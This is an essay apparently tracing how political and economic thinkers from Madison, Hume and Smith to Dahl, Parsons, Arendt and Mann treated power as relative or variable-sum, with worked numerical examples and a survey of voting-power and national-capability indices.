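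Madison reckoned that no country can keep a standing army larger than one hundredth of its population, or one twenty-fifth of those able to bear arms. For the United States, this meant at most 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers, opposed by a militia of nearly half a million citizens. The militia would therefore outnumber the army by about 17 to 1 if the army had 30,000 men, and by about 20 to 1 if it had 25,000. His fractions allow a slightly larger margin of 24 to 1, if one in 25 of those able to fight joined the army and all the rest turned out against it.

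Madison relied on organization as well as numbers. The militiamen would be armed, with officers chosen from among themselves, and state governments that they trusted would lead them. This meets Hobbes's objection that a crowd without common direction cancels its own strength. It also changes Locke's comparison, because the citizens facing the commander are no longer single men.

The figures do not account for how well each side fights. If one regular soldier were worth two militiamen, the militia's advantage would fall to between 8 and 10 to 1, and at 17 to 20 militiamen per soldier it would disappear. Hamilton had stated this condition in No. 29 of *The Federalist Papers*, where he wrote that an army could never threaten liberty while a large body of citizens was "little, if at all, inferior to them in discipline and the use of arms". Better weapons for the army alone could reverse the balance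 without any extra recruits, and the limit of one soldier in a hundred people would matter little if machines could do soldiers' work.

Madison also assumed that Americans would never agree to a large permanent army. According to a commentary on *Federalist No. 46* on the website of the gun-rights scholar Dave Kopel, he was right for about a century and a half. The commentary's account of school segregation suggests two more limits to the militia count. Southern states' formal resistance to desegregation ended when Congress cut off federal education money in 1964, so a central government can prevail over states without outfighting them. The states had been using their independence to keep Black children out of white schools, so power that protects a state from the central government does not necessarily protect the people inside it.

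### Limits on parchment

Madison's other answer concerned the branches of a single government. American state constitutions commonly set out carefully what each branch could do and relied on these "parchment barriers" to keep the branches within their limits. In *Federalist 48* (1788), Madison argued that experience had shown this to work far less well than people had hoped. He thought the weaker branches needed a better defence against the stronger, and that in the states the strongest was the legislature, which was drawing all power to itself.

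Madison's view of what written promises can do was thus close to Hobbes's. In No. 51, published the same month, he proposed giving the officials in each branch the constitutional means to resist the others and a personal motive to do so. A president, for example, can veto a bill that would strip his office of its powers, and his attachment to those powers gives him a motive to use the veto. Madison also wanted to split the legislature, the strongest branch, into two chambers, which would narrow the gap between the branches without strengthening the weaker ones.

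Hobbes thought that dividing power in this way caused wars. He blamed the English civil war on the opinion that King, Lords and Commons each held part of the sovereign power, and wrote that opposing armies could never have formed without it. Madison feared the opposite danger. The University of Louisville's *On the Separation of Powers and Checks and Balances* notes that Publius defined tyranny as the accumulation of all powers in the same hands, "whether of one, a few, or many". Hobbes and Madison disagreed partly about what rivals do when neither can win outright. Hobbes expected them to fight, whereas Madison's plan requires them to keep bargaining.

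Hobbes, Locke and Madison all expected enforced law to settle disputes between neighbours, regardless of which neighbour was stronger. But protection against rulers depends on whether someone else can make them comply, which is still a question of relative power.

The same applies to powerful private parties. Suppose that, in the earlier example of controllers and recipients, a court has officers with a capacity of 1,000. At the start the controllers have 100 and the recipients 10, so the court can enforce its rulings against either, and the recipients' weakness does them little harm. Some years later the controllers have 10,000 and the recipients 100. If the court still has 1,000, it has only a tenth of the controllers' capacity, even if the law has not changed. With the recipients' help it would have 1,100. To regain its old advantage of ten to one over the controllers, the court would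 need 100,000. Taxes on the controllers could pay for some of that, if the court began collecting them while it was still stronger than they were.

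## National wealth and national power, 1684 to 1776

Unlike Hobbes's two farmers, the kings of Europe had no court to settle their quarrels. Each had to judge his safety by comparing his forces with his neighbours', and armies and fleets cost money. This made it easy to conclude that a country's wealth, like its army, mattered only in comparison with other countries'. Many seventeenth- and eighteenth-century writers on trade, whom later economists called mercantilists, reached that conclusion or came close to it.

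The mercantilists got their name from their opponents. The Marquis de Mirabeau attacked the "mercantile system" in 1763, and Adam Smith made the idea famous in 1776. The historian A. V. Judges denied that there had ever been a living mercantilist doctrine in a 1939 lecture, excerpted in the Erasmus Forum's *Free Trade Truths* (2023). Blanc and Desmedt (2014) accept that policies such as the English Navigation Acts were real but dispute that writers of the time generally confused wealth with gold and silver.

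The economist Jacob Viner reconstructed mercantilist reasoning in *Power versus Plenty as Objectives of Foreign Policy in the Seventeenth and Eighteenth Centuries* (1948). In his account, mercantilists applied the maxim that one man's gain is another man's loss to whole countries. They also tended to identify wealth with money, and cared about how much of it a country had compared with others. If the amount of money in the world was fixed, the amount of wealth was fixed too, and a country could gain only at others' expense. Viner thought they had reached this view "by sheer analogy" with military power, which he called "in truth a relative matter".

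Suppose two rival countries hold 40 and 60 tonnes of silver. If the poorer one earns another 20 tonnes by trading with a third country, both have 60. If a storm sinks 20 tonnes of the richer one's silver instead, both have 40. Someone who cares only about the ratio has no reason to prefer the first outcome. Viner reported that at least one mercantilist took this reasoning so far as to count plague, famine or a failed harvest in a neighbouring country as an economic advantage.

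### Austria over all

The lawyer Philipp Wilhelm von Hörnigk published *Austria Over All If She Only Will* anonymously in 1684, the year after a Turkish army besieged Vienna. He held that a country's might and riches depended on what its neighbours possessed. By "all" he meant Christian Europe, which he compared with the lands of the House of Austria. In the full German subtitle he proposed to raise those lands above every other state in Europe. A tract from the same year had prompted him to write. It argued that Germans would surpass the French in riches and strength if they gave up French goods and kept their money at home. Such advice could not put every country that followed it ahead of the others.

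Hörnigk also described a country's might in terms other than rank, as a surplus of gold, silver and everything else it needs, drawn as far as possible from its own resources and without depending on foreigners. Since the surplus includes "everything else", he was not simply confusing wealth with metal. He wanted independence for a practical reason. In a chapter on Austria's changed political position, he wrote that a century earlier the emperor could count on the German princes for help against the Turks, but now hardly anyone would help a neighbour without payment in cash. A ruler with no money of his own would become the servant of his friends as well as his enemies. Even here, the value of money depends partly on what rivals can pay, because an ally who sells his help can sell it to the other side.

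He set out nine rules. Austrians should survey all their soil, turn their raw materials into finished goods at home, and increase the population. They should keep gold and silver in the country and in circulation, and do without foreign products where they could. If they had to import something, they should pay for it in goods and preferably buy it unfinished. They should sell their own surplus abroad for gold and silver. They should never import anything that Austria already produced in sufficient quantity and quality, even from an ally. He thought it better to pay two thalers for an article if the money stayed in the country than one if it left.

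Much of what Hörnigk proposed, such as finding suitable crops for neglected fields, would have made Austria richer without making anybody poorer. But his main practical proposal was to ban four kinds of foreign manufactures: woollens, linens, silks and "French wares". He put the annual cost of these imports at eighteen or twenty million gulden, then lowered the figure to ten million to forestall objections. He wrote that the money was going to strangers who were "mostly our enemies", and he expected the ban to put foreign craftsmen out of work and force them to come to Austria for a living. If two enemies' treasuries each start with 100 gulden and one pays the other 10, the gap between them becomes 20, twice the payment.

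*Austria Supreme (if it so Wishes)* had more than twenty known editions in its first hundred years, according to the publisher of a modern translation. It strongly influenced economic policy in Austria, Prussia and other German states, according to the introduction to the translated excerpts on the German History in Documents site. Governments elsewhere used similar methods. Smith's later list of them included high import duties, outright prohibitions, export subsidies, commercial treaties and colonies. The Swedish economic historian Eli Heckscher wrote in 1936 that the period's constant commercial rivalry came from the combination of rulers' interest in power and a belief that the world's wealth could not increase, and that this rivalry easily turned into war.

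### Hume on rich neighbours

In *Of the Jealousy of Trade*, an essay from the late 1750s, the Scottish philosopher David Hume attacked the belief that a trading country can flourish only at its neighbours' expense. He argued that growth in one country usually enriches the countries around it.

Hume gave two reasons why a country gains from its neighbours' wealth. The first is that it can learn from them. He claimed that every improvement in British farming and manufacture over the previous two centuries had come from copying foreigners. The British first imported a new product, complaining that it drained them of money, and later learned to make it themselves. The second is that poor neighbours make bad customers, because a country with no industry has nothing to exchange for British goods.

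Hume asked whether a country that depends on one great manufacture, as England did on wool, should fear foreigners learning to make the same goods. He answered that total demand for woollen cloth may also grow, and if it doesn't, the workers can turn to linen, silk or iron. He thought this answer failed only for a people like the Dutch, who had little land and few products of their own and lived by carrying and brokering other countries' goods. He accepted that they had reason to fear their neighbours would one day do this work themselves, although he expected that to take generations.

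In *Of Commerce* (1752), Hume argued that commerce makes a state more powerful, but he began with the case against this. Once farming improves, a country needs fewer people to grow its food. The rest can make luxuries or serve in the ruler's fleets and armies, but the same people can't do both. Hume thought that Sparta, which had no commerce, was more powerful than any modern state with an equal population. Modern European countries kept no more than one soldier for every hundred people, a proportion Madison would later use to argue against the fear of a federal army.

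Hume nevertheless thought that modern rulers could not copy Sparta. Few people will accept such hardship unless they live in a small, free state that is almost always at war. Most work hard only when there is something they want to buy. Without manufactures, farmers have no reason to produce a surplus, so a ruler who suddenly needs an army has no spare workers to recruit and no food for them. Trade and industry, he wrote, are "a stock of labour", which serves people's comfort in peacetime and which the state can draw on in war.

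Consider two hypothetical countries with 1,000 workers each. In the first, there is little to buy, and it takes 950 workers to feed everybody. In the second, farmers work harder and more skilfully because they want manufactured goods, so 600 workers can grow the food and 400 can make cloth and furniture. If war comes, the second country can tax its people until they buy less furniture, and turn 200 of the 400 into soldiers without anyone going hungry. The first can spare at most 50 workers.

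So commerce adds to a ruler's power as Hobbes defines it in *Leviathan*, as present means to some future good. But in *Of Commerce* Hume was comparing a country that trades with one that does not, so his argument doesn't show that two trading rivals both become safer. Applied to the neighbours in *Of the Jealousy of Trade*, it implies that their stock of labour grows as well. Suppose trade raises the number of men Britain can spare for war from 200,000 to 300,000, and the number France can spare from 400,000 to 800,000. Britain is richer and has 50 percent more soldiers, but its strength has fallen from half of France's to three-eighths.

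Hume ended the later essay by saying that, as a British subject as well as a man, he prayed for the flourishing commerce of "even France itself". Britain and France were then fighting the Seven Years' War, but he didn't discuss how the French king might use the added wealth. His remark about the Dutch comes closest to the problem of relative power. He wrote that their commerce was as large as it had been a century earlier, when they were among the great powers, but that they no longer had the same political importance. He also noted that they had mortgaged all their revenues, which may be enough to explain their decline. Even without the debt, a country whose trade stood still while its rivals' grew would probably have lost influence.

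Hume saw a much more direct link between wealth and power within a country than between countries. Where riches are in few hands, he wrote in *Of Commerce*, the rich "must enjoy all the power" and will readily combine to put the whole burden of taxation on the poor. He also thought great inequality weakened the state, because when wealth is widely spread, many people can each pay a little tax with hardly any effect on how they live. Although he thought one country's riches usually help its neighbours, he believed a few citizens' riches can endanger the rest. The difference is that rich and poor citizens share a government, and whoever controls it decides who pays the taxes.

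### Smith on trade and defence

Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* (1776) brings the two questions together. In book IV he complained that mercantilist maxims had taught nations that their interest lay in "beggaring all their neighbours". He argued that trade carried on without force benefits both countries, though not always equally. Unequal gains do not weaken his argument about wealth, because the country that gains less is still better off than before, but they matter a good deal when comparing countries' military strength.

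Adam Smith wrote that a neighbour's wealth is dangerous in war and politics but advantageous in trade. A rich neighbour can keep a larger fleet than ours, but can also buy more from us. Smith thought total wealth could grow or shrink, but he still judged a country's military strength relative to that of other countries.

When wealth and security conflicted, Adam Smith put security first. The Navigation Acts reserved much of England's trade for English ships and excluded foreign carriers, above all the Dutch, from it. Smith accepted that this made England poorer, because with fewer foreign ships in its ports the country paid more for imports and got less for its exports. He still called the Acts perhaps the wisest of England's commercial regulations, since defence matters much more than opulence. He valued them partly because they reduced the naval power of Holland, the only country whose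 fleet could then endanger England. A mercantilist could have used the same argument. Smith approved of a policy that made England poorer because it also weakened a rival, although he would have thought this absurd as a way of getting rich.

Smith is more hopeful about wealth and war in Book V. He thought that rich, settled nations in ancient times had trouble defending themselves against poor, warlike ones. Firearms reversed this because they are expensive, which gives the advantage to the nation that can best afford them. Wealth therefore became a better protection than it had been for Rome, but the protection comes from being richer than the attacker. The advantage also depends on the weapons of the time, since a cheap weapon that worked as well as a cannon would remove much of it.

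### Power and plenty

Historians used to say that mercantilists wanted power and the economists who came after them wanted wealth. Heckscher thought the two groups differed most in their means, but he too held that governments before the nineteenth century put power ahead of wealth. In an article replying to him, Viner pointed out that Heckscher, despite his wide reading, had not quoted one mercantilist who said that power should be a nation's only aim or that wealth mattered only because it served power.

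Viner believed that practically every mercantilist would have agreed that wealth is essential to power, that power helps a country gain and keep wealth, that each is worth having for its own sake, and that the two go together in the long run, although a country may have to give up some wealth for a time to be safe. He supported this with what he called a more or less random sample of writings, full of phrases such as "power and plenty" and "profit and security". Even Colbert, Louis XIV's minister and the hardest case for Viner, wrote that good princes always think first of their subjects' advantage. Colbert may have been flattering the king, but Viner could find no reason to think the sentiment false. Magnusson (2015), in *The Political Economy of Mercantilism*, likewise concludes that mercantilism was a system of both power and wealth.

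If Viner is right, Smith and the mercantilists disagreed less about what a nation should want than about how it could become rich. Smith's defence of the Navigation Acts nearly restates Viner's fourth proposition. Hume and Smith rejected the idea that a country can grow rich only if others grow poorer. Mercantilists had borrowed that idea from war, where it had some basis, and disproving it for the cloth trade does not disprove it for fleets. According to Read, Gilpin, two centuries later, dropped the mercantilists' premise about wealth but kept their premise about power.

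Hume and Smith did not rule out that some wealth is relative. Viner thought the mercantilists were right that overseas markets, fisheries, the carrying trade and the slave trade were important sources of wealth, and that only countries ready to use military force could be sure of them. Two countries can both grow richer by trading cloth for wine, but a country that uses its navy to drive a rival's boats off a fishing ground gains the fish at the rival's expense.

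## Whether power is a fixed sum, 1922 to 2011

Hume and Smith had argued that countries can all grow richer at once, but neither showed that they can all grow more powerful. The belief that the amount of power is fixed is much older than the mercantilists. Read cites the political scientist Benedict Anderson on traditional Javanese thought, in which the universe held a constant amount of power, so a ruler who concentrated it in himself left less of it elsewhere. Anderson thought that even Europeans probably had no other idea of power until the Industrial Revolution. Twentieth-century sociologists and political scientists disputed whether power is fixed, and their answers depended a good deal on how they defined power and tried to observe it.

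Max Weber defined power as the probability of getting one's way despite resistance, in a work published in 1922, two years after his death. Suppose two sisters inherit a house, and one wants to sell it while the other wants to keep it. If the first sister's chance of getting her way rises from 60% to 70%, the second's falls from 40% to 30%, so power between them is a fixed sum. But Weber's definition also covers cases where nobody resists, because it concerns whether a person would succeed if somebody did. If each sister inherits her own house, each can become more likely to get her way with it without reducing the other's chance.

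Robert Dahl's definition of power, as getting someone to do what he would not otherwise do, is a simplified version of Weber's, according to Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), began with a man who stands on a street corner and commands all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who makes them turn off the road they usually take does have power over them. Dahl therefore measured A's power over B as the difference between two probabilities:

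M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B does something if A acts, and p₂ is the probability that B does it if A doesn't act. In Dahl's example, a student, Jones, has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his teacher politely asks him to read it and the chance stays at 1%, the teacher has no power over Jones's reading. If the teacher threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99%, M is 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. M can also be negative, as when a father asks his son to stay at home and mow the lawn, and the son always responds by going swimming instead.

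The formula does not require Jones to be worse off. He may resent the threat and still be glad he read the book, but M is 0.98 whether he is glad or not. The formula also allows two people to gain power over each other at the same time. Suppose two neighbouring farmers each have a 20% chance of helping with the other's harvest unasked, and a 50% chance if asked. Each has a power of 0.3 over the other. After some years of returned favours, the chance of help is 90% if asked and still 20% if not, so each has a power of 0.7.

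An opponent can reduce a person's power under Dahl's definition. In another of Dahl's examples, the Senate has a 40% chance of raising taxes if the President appeals for it on television and a 10% chance if he doesn't, so his power is 0.3. If the leader of the other party can reply the next evening and bring the 40% chance down to 20%, the President's power is only 0.1, although his speech is as good as before. The effect of his capacity depends on his opponent's capacity, as the resistance claim holds, but the definition of power hasn't changed.

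Dahl also gave a reason to doubt that power has a total. He could get ten students to come to an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the people who parked near his office from overstaying. He thought no one could say who had more power without an arbitrary rule for combining the kind of act, the number of people and the change in probability into a single scale. Anyone who claims that the sum of power is fixed, or that it has grown, needs such a scale.

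### How a neutral definition came to require a loser

Dahl's definition leaves room for both sides to gain, but most of the research that followed it did not. Read traces this to the phrase "would not otherwise do". Nobody can observe what B would have done if A had left him alone, so researchers had to guess, and nearly all of them guessed that he would have followed his preferences or interests. They could then be confident of having found power only where B acted against those preferences or interests. The political scientist Nelson Polsby recommended studying direct conflict, as the nearest thing to an experiment. Conflict is a reasonable test of power, but a researcher who studies only conflict will find that one side always gains at the other's expense.

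Dahl noticed a similar change in his own concept. With two colleagues he ranked 34 American senators by their influence over the Senate's votes between 1946 and 1954. His formula compared how the Senate acted when a senator worked for a bill with how it acted when he did nothing. No records showed who had worked for what, so the researchers used recorded votes, which are always for or against, and compared the senators in pairs. Senator George ranked above Senator Knowland if a bill was more likely to pass when George favoured it and Knowland opposed it than when their positions were reversed. Two senators can't both rank above each other, so this version of influence was relative by construction.

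Dahl wrote that the research had "subtly altered" the concept, and he blamed the limits of the data. He worried most about a flaw he called the problem of the chameleon. A senator who guesses how the majority will vote, and votes with it, looks influential without influencing anybody.

In *Who Governs?* (1961) Dahl studied decisions in New Haven on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. He judged influence by whose proposals succeeded, found that different people were most influential in each area, and concluded that no single elite ran the city. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in 1962 that power has a second "face", the ability to prevent a proposal from coming up at all. If a factory owner can make sure that the council never discusses smoke, he wins without a vote for researchers to count. This was a good objection, but their account of power still had winners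 and losers. Read points out that Bachrach and Baratz confined power to conflicts in which one side can threaten severe sanctions, and called everything else influence.

The British theorist Steven Lukes added a third face of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He argued that the most effective power shapes what people want, so that they never object. By his definition, A has power over B only where what A does to B goes against B's interests. B therefore always loses, which excludes the case of the two farmers. But even this doesn't strictly fix the sum, because A might gain less than B loses, or gain nothing.

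In his second edition, in 2005, Lukes dropped the requirement that power harm those subject to it. According to Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Lukes called the requirement a mistake and gave seat belts, teaching and parenting as examples of power that can benefit the person subject to it. He now treated domination as only one kind of power. Read suggests that the old definition had worked against Lukes's own sympathies. People who want to overthrow an oppressor need power over him and some power over one another, as when a strike committee keeps its members from drifting back to work. If all power harmed those subject to it, they could only replace one set of dominators with another.

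Lukes still required that power serve the interests of whoever exercises it, which Baldwin thinks makes cases such as Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union hard to analyse. Lukes had also come to accept that one person can have conflicting interests. He had discussed a study of Gary, Indiana, where steelworkers put up with poisonous air. Baldwin objects that Lukes kept assuming that cleaner air would have cost no jobs, when the whole question depended on whether it would. A steelworker who keeps his wages but develops chest trouble has both gained and lost by the company's power, and it isn't obvious whether a fixed-sum account should count him as a winner or a loser.

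In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the American political scientist William Riker proposed to treat democratic politics as purely zero-sum. He admitted that the participants also had "common advantages", as Read quotes him, but left them out so that he could concentrate on "how to win".

Suppose that in a legislature of 100 members, the winning side can take one unit from each loser. A majority of 51 takes 49 units, or 0.96 for each winner, while a majority of 60 takes 40, or 0.67 each. Winners therefore have a reason to keep their coalition small, the conclusion that made Riker's book well known. They have no such reason if the legislature is voting for a harbour worth two units to every member. Riker's simplification, which treats the total as fixed, is useful for votes that only redistribute but misleading for votes like the one on the harbour. Some voting indices make a similar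 simplification by dividing a total power of 1 among the voters.

### Power as a kind of credit

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons made the fullest case that the sum of power can change. He was answering C. Wright Mills, whose *The Power Elite* (1956) argued that a small, privileged and irresponsible class was gathering the real power in the United States. In *The Distribution of Power in American Society*, Parsons (1957) objected that Mills recognised only one use of power, in which one group gets what it wants by preventing another from getting what it wants. He called this the "zero-sum" concept. Read thinks Parsons was chiefly responsible for bringing that term into writing about power, along with "power-to" and "power-over". Later theorists disputed how those two are related.

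The fixed-sum objection fits Mills less well than Parsons supposed. In *The Structure of Power in American Society*, Mills (1958) wrote that the decisions of a few men now change the conditions under which most people live. He thought circumstances limited these men less than they limited other people, and less than they limited men in other periods of history. The comparison with other periods allows total power to grow, because an elite that can do more than any earlier elite need not have taken all of its additional power from the people it rules.

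Parsons compared power to wealth, which people must produce before anyone can divide it. In a 1963 article he extended the comparison to money and banking, and Read sets out the argument in detail. If 1,000 people deposit £100 each, a bank can keep £20,000 in its vault and lend the other £80,000 to firms. The depositors still regard their £100,000 as money they can spend, and the firms have £80,000 to spend as well. The bank has added to purchasing power, and if the firms invest wisely, everybody may end up richer.

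Citizens do something similar, Parsons argued, when they commit themselves to obeying a government's laws and supporting its policies. Because they don't settle in advance everything the government will do, its leaders can use this general support for new projects, as a bank uses deposits for new loans. His main example was the New Deal, the large expansion of the American government's role in the economy in the 1930s. Coercion is necessary but secondary in both systems. Banks could not lend if the law didn't make borrowers repay, and governments could not pursue common goals if everybody were free to ignore them.

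Parsons allowed that power can be a fixed sum, but only as a special case. In an economy with no net new investment, one person's gain in wealth is another's loss. The same is true of power when officials and citizens only carry out their routine duties and no leader attempts anything new, though everyone still benefits from what earlier leaders created.

Power can also shrink. In the example, the bank can pay only 200 of its 1,000 depositors at once, so it fails if most of them lose confidence on the same day. Parsons thought that the McCarthyism of the 1950s, with its reckless accusations of disloyalty, had damaged trust in American government in a similar way. To see how such a loss might work, suppose a tax office has the staff to prosecute 2% of households, and 99% pay without pressure. It can easily pursue the other 1%. If distrust spreads and 20% stop paying, it can prosecute only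 one in ten of them. With the same staff, the office has lost most of its power to collect taxes, and the households that stopped paying haven't gained the power to build roads or run schools with the money.

The comparison with money has weaknesses. Chazel (1964), in *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence*, objected that power, unlike money, sets up a hierarchy between people and exists before anybody recognises it as legitimate. A shopper owes the baker nothing more after paying for bread, but a citizen who has agreed to obey may receive orders for years. Bank depositors can also usually close their accounts, whereas citizens often cannot withdraw their agreement to obey.

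The British sociologist Anthony Giddens developed the point about hierarchy in *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968). He called Parsons's treatment of power at least as partisan as the view Parsons wanted to replace, and said it left out most of what the two sides were arguing about. Even by Parsons's definition, somebody always has power over somebody else, but Giddens thought Parsons had almost left this out of his analysis. If we describe the New Deal as newly created power, we learn that the government could do more, but not whom it could now command.

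Giddens was not defending a fixed sum. In a later book, *The Constitution of Society* (1984), he wrote that power enables people as well as constraining them. Read finds this true but too general, because it also applies to a plantation, where the owner's power "enables" the slaves to accomplish certain tasks. The important difference between arrangements of power is how much choice they leave to the people under them.

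Read himself criticizes Parsons for never explaining how power reaches people or groups below the level of government. Read compares him to an economist who can track a country's total income but can say nothing about a typical household's. Parsons's theory could therefore be right without refuting Mills, since an elite might gain power while the society as a whole, and most of the people in it, lost it.

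### Arendt on acting together

The German-born political philosopher Hannah Arendt defined power in *On Violence* (1970) as the human ability to act "in concert". In her view, power never belongs to an individual, and a group has it only as long as the group keeps together. By this definition, a hundred villagers who meet to rebuild a bridge gain a power that none of them had alone, without taking it from anyone else, and lose it when they go home.

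Arendt held that violence is the opposite of power, and that rulers turn to terror when they have lost their power. She pointed to Vietnam, where the American army had far greater means of violence and still failed against guerrillas who were badly equipped but well organised. Read replies that the guerrillas also used violence very effectively, and that a ruler who governs by terror depends on a secret police whose members act together. Arendt conceded that power and violence usually appear together, which is hard to reconcile with calling them opposites. She was right, though, that an army's equipment doesn't measure how many people will support it.

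If she was right about the nature of power, wealth can't supply it, because money can buy tools for the villagers but can't make them turn up. A rich country whose citizens won't cooperate might have less power, in her sense, than a poor one whose citizens will. Unlike the mercantilists' reason, this one doesn't depend on any rival.

Arendt's account does little to explain what happens when two such groups oppose each other. Suppose people on one bank of a river join together to divert it, and people on the other bank join together to stop them. Both groups have power as she defines it, but her definition doesn't help predict who will get the water. Read compares her concept to a switch that is either on or off, which makes it hard to use for judging whether a group has more power than another, or than it once had.

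### Collective and distributive power

The sociologist Michael Mann included both conflict and cooperation in his account of power in the first volume of *The Sources of Social Power* (1986). Distributive power is A's power over B, and its amount is fixed, so one can gain only what the other loses. Collective power is the power A and B have together over a third party or over nature. The reference entry *collective and distributive power* traces the distinction to Parsons's essay on American society.

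Mann used the distinction to explain the first states, which arose in Mesopotamia, Egypt, China and elsewhere from around 3000 BC. Read reports that Mann described these states as great creations of collective power but speculated that they left most of their people worse off. Rulers could exploit people who had nowhere else to go, and Mann wrote that the "closing of the escape route" forced these people to accept civilisation.

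Suppose a valley has 100 households with a capacity of 10 each, and they dig canals that triple the valley's total capacity. In one version they share the gain equally, and in the other a single household takes control of the water. For the last row, suppose again that each side's chance of winning a dispute equals its share.

| | Before the canals | Gain shared equally | One household controls the water |
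|---|---|---|---|
| Whole valley | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Each ordinary household | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Controlling household | none | none | 1,020 |
| An ordinary household's share of the total | 1% | 1% | 0.67% |
| Its chance in a dispute with the strongest household | 50% | 50% | 1.9% |

The valley's collective power is the same in the last two columns, so it could hold back a flood or a band of raiders equally well in either. Even in the last column, each ordinary household has twice the capacity it had before the canals. But it was once as strong as any other household, and now it would almost certainly lose a dispute with the one that controls the water. Mann judged the early states more harshly, since he thought most people had lost more than they gained.

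The 99 ordinary households together still have 1,980 against the controlling household's 1,020. They could win if they acted together, so the controlling household's position depends partly on keeping them apart. Arendt's kind of power therefore matters even in a contest over shares, though she preferred not to discuss it in those terms.

A group can increase its power over nature without taking anything from others, but not its power over outsiders. Read finds this in Machiavelli, who thought that the Senate and people of Rome could both gain power only by conquering someone else, and that they turned on each other once they had no external enemy.

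Cooperation can sometimes increase power even between opponents in the same group. Mark Haugaard argued in 2010, as Read reports, that democratic elections do this by leaving the losers able to win later. A party with a 45% chance of winning a fight for permanent control will probably never govern. If it has the same chance in each of ten separate elections, its chance of winning at least one is 99.7%, and its rival's chance rises from 55% to almost 100%. Both parties are therefore more likely to govern at some point, although each election still has only one winner. Read adds that this depends on the losers having a real prospect of winning, since a permanent minority could vote in all ten elections and never govern.

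A growing total is therefore weak evidence about any particular member's power. In the running example, the combined capacity of controllers and recipients grows about 92-fold, but the recipients' share shrinks. Read wants a better variable-sum theory, and says it must explain how gains in the total reach individuals, households and classes. He doesn't require that everybody gain, which he calls impossible. He also calls it a bad standard even for judging reforms, because the most powerful people in any existing regime could then block every change that reduced their power.

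## Measuring power as a share, 1954 to 2026

Dahl doubted that anyone could add up power without an arbitrary rule for combining different kinds of act. Other scholars accepted such a rule to get a number. They counted votes, soldiers or tonnes of steel, and expressed each actor's power as a share of the total. Shares add up to 100%, so one actor's share can rise only if another's falls. This measure is relative by construction, so it can't be used to test whether everybody could become more powerful at once. Researchers can still check whether actors with bigger shares get their way more often.

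### Votes

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published the first widely used index of voting power in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). They imagined the members of a committee joining a coalition one at a time, in every possible order, and credited each order to the member who turned the coalition from losing to winning. The American lawyer John Banzhaf used a simpler count in *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965). He listed the winning coalitions and counted, for each voter, how many of them would lose without that voter.

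Suppose Anna has 50 votes in a company, Ben has 49 and Clara has 1, and a motion needs 51. Three coalitions can win: Anna and Ben, Anna and Clara, and all three together. Anna is indispensable to all three coalitions, Ben only to the first and Clara only to the second. That makes five cases in total, so Banzhaf's index gives Anna 3/5 and the others 1/5 each. Shapley and Shubik's method credits Anna with four of the six possible voting orders and the others with one each. By both measures, Ben's 49 votes give him no more power than Clara's single vote gives her.

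Ben's index would stay at 1/5 if he held any number of votes from 1 to 49 and Clara held the rest of their 50. But if Ben held 49 and Anna sold one vote to Clara, the holdings would be 49, 49 and 2. Any two of the three could then pass a motion, so each would have an index of 1/3, and Ben would have gained power from a sale he took no part in.

Banzhaf's own case was the governing board of Nassau County, New York, whose members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, with 16 needed to pass a measure. Any two of the three largest members could pass one together. The three smallest had only 14 votes even when joined by a member with 9, so their 5 votes out of 30 never affected a result.

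Both indices divide a total of 1 among the voters, so they cannot show a gain that all the voters share. Banzhaf's count also gives the chance that a person's vote decides the matter if everyone else votes by tossing a coin. If three equal partners need a unanimous vote, each partner's vote decides only when both of the others vote yes, a chance of 1/4. Under a simple majority, it decides whenever the other two disagree, a chance of 1/2. Changing from unanimity to a majority therefore doubles each partner's chance of deciding, though each still has a third of the total. Whether the partners should welcome the change depends on what they want. A partner who mainly wants to block proposals could always do so under unanimity, but has only a 75% chance under majority rule.

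The coin tosses are also this method's weak point. If Anna and Ben detest each other and never vote together, every motion that passes will need Clara, and Ben's 49 votes will be worthless.

### An index of states

States have no agreed number of votes, so scholars of war count their resources. J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey set out the best-known measure in 1972, for a research project on the history of war called the Correlates of War. In the Composite Index of National Capability, as Wikipedia's *Composite Index of National Capability* explains it, each component is a state's percentage of the world total, and the state's score is the average of six of them:

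CINC = (military spending + military personnel + iron and steel production + energy consumption + total population + urban population) ÷ 6

*The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook on conflict research, notes that it is hard to find a study of conflict that doesn't use the index. A country with a score of 1 would have everything the index counts.

Suppose a country has 20 units of each resource out of a world total of 100, so its score is 0.20. A generation later it has 30 units of each, and the rest of the world has gone from 80 to 170. The country has grown by half on all six measures, but its score has fallen to 0.15. If a plague had instead cut the rest of the world from 80 to 20 while the country stayed at 20, its score would have risen to 0.50. Viner's mercantilist, who counted a neighbour's plague as an economic advantage, was reasoning in the same way. The scores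 also depend on which states are counted. When a new state joins with previously uncounted resources, every other state's score falls.

Averaging gives a 1% share of the world's steel the same weight as a 1% share of its soldiers. It also counts population twice, which raises the scores of large, poor countries. Michael Beckley, in *The Power of Nations* (2018), argues that gross measures of this kind, including GDP, are misleading because they don't subtract what a country must spend on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. As a rough measure of what is left over, he multiplies GDP by GDP per head.

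Suppose two countries each produce $1 trillion a year, one with 100 million people and $10,000 per head, the other with a billion people and $1,000 per head. Their GDPs are equal. The second is ten times as strong on the index's population measures, but the first is ten times as strong by Beckley's product. Beckley tested his measure on wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years and found it predicted outcomes better than gross measures. He concludes that the usual figures exaggerate the strength of countries such as China.

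*The Balance of Power and War* describes a more literal version of the same idea, "surplus domestic product", which Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed in 2020. They subtract from GDP the minimum a country must spend to keep its population alive. If that costs $800 a head in the two countries above, the first has $920 billion left and the second has $200 billion, a ratio of 4.6 to 1.

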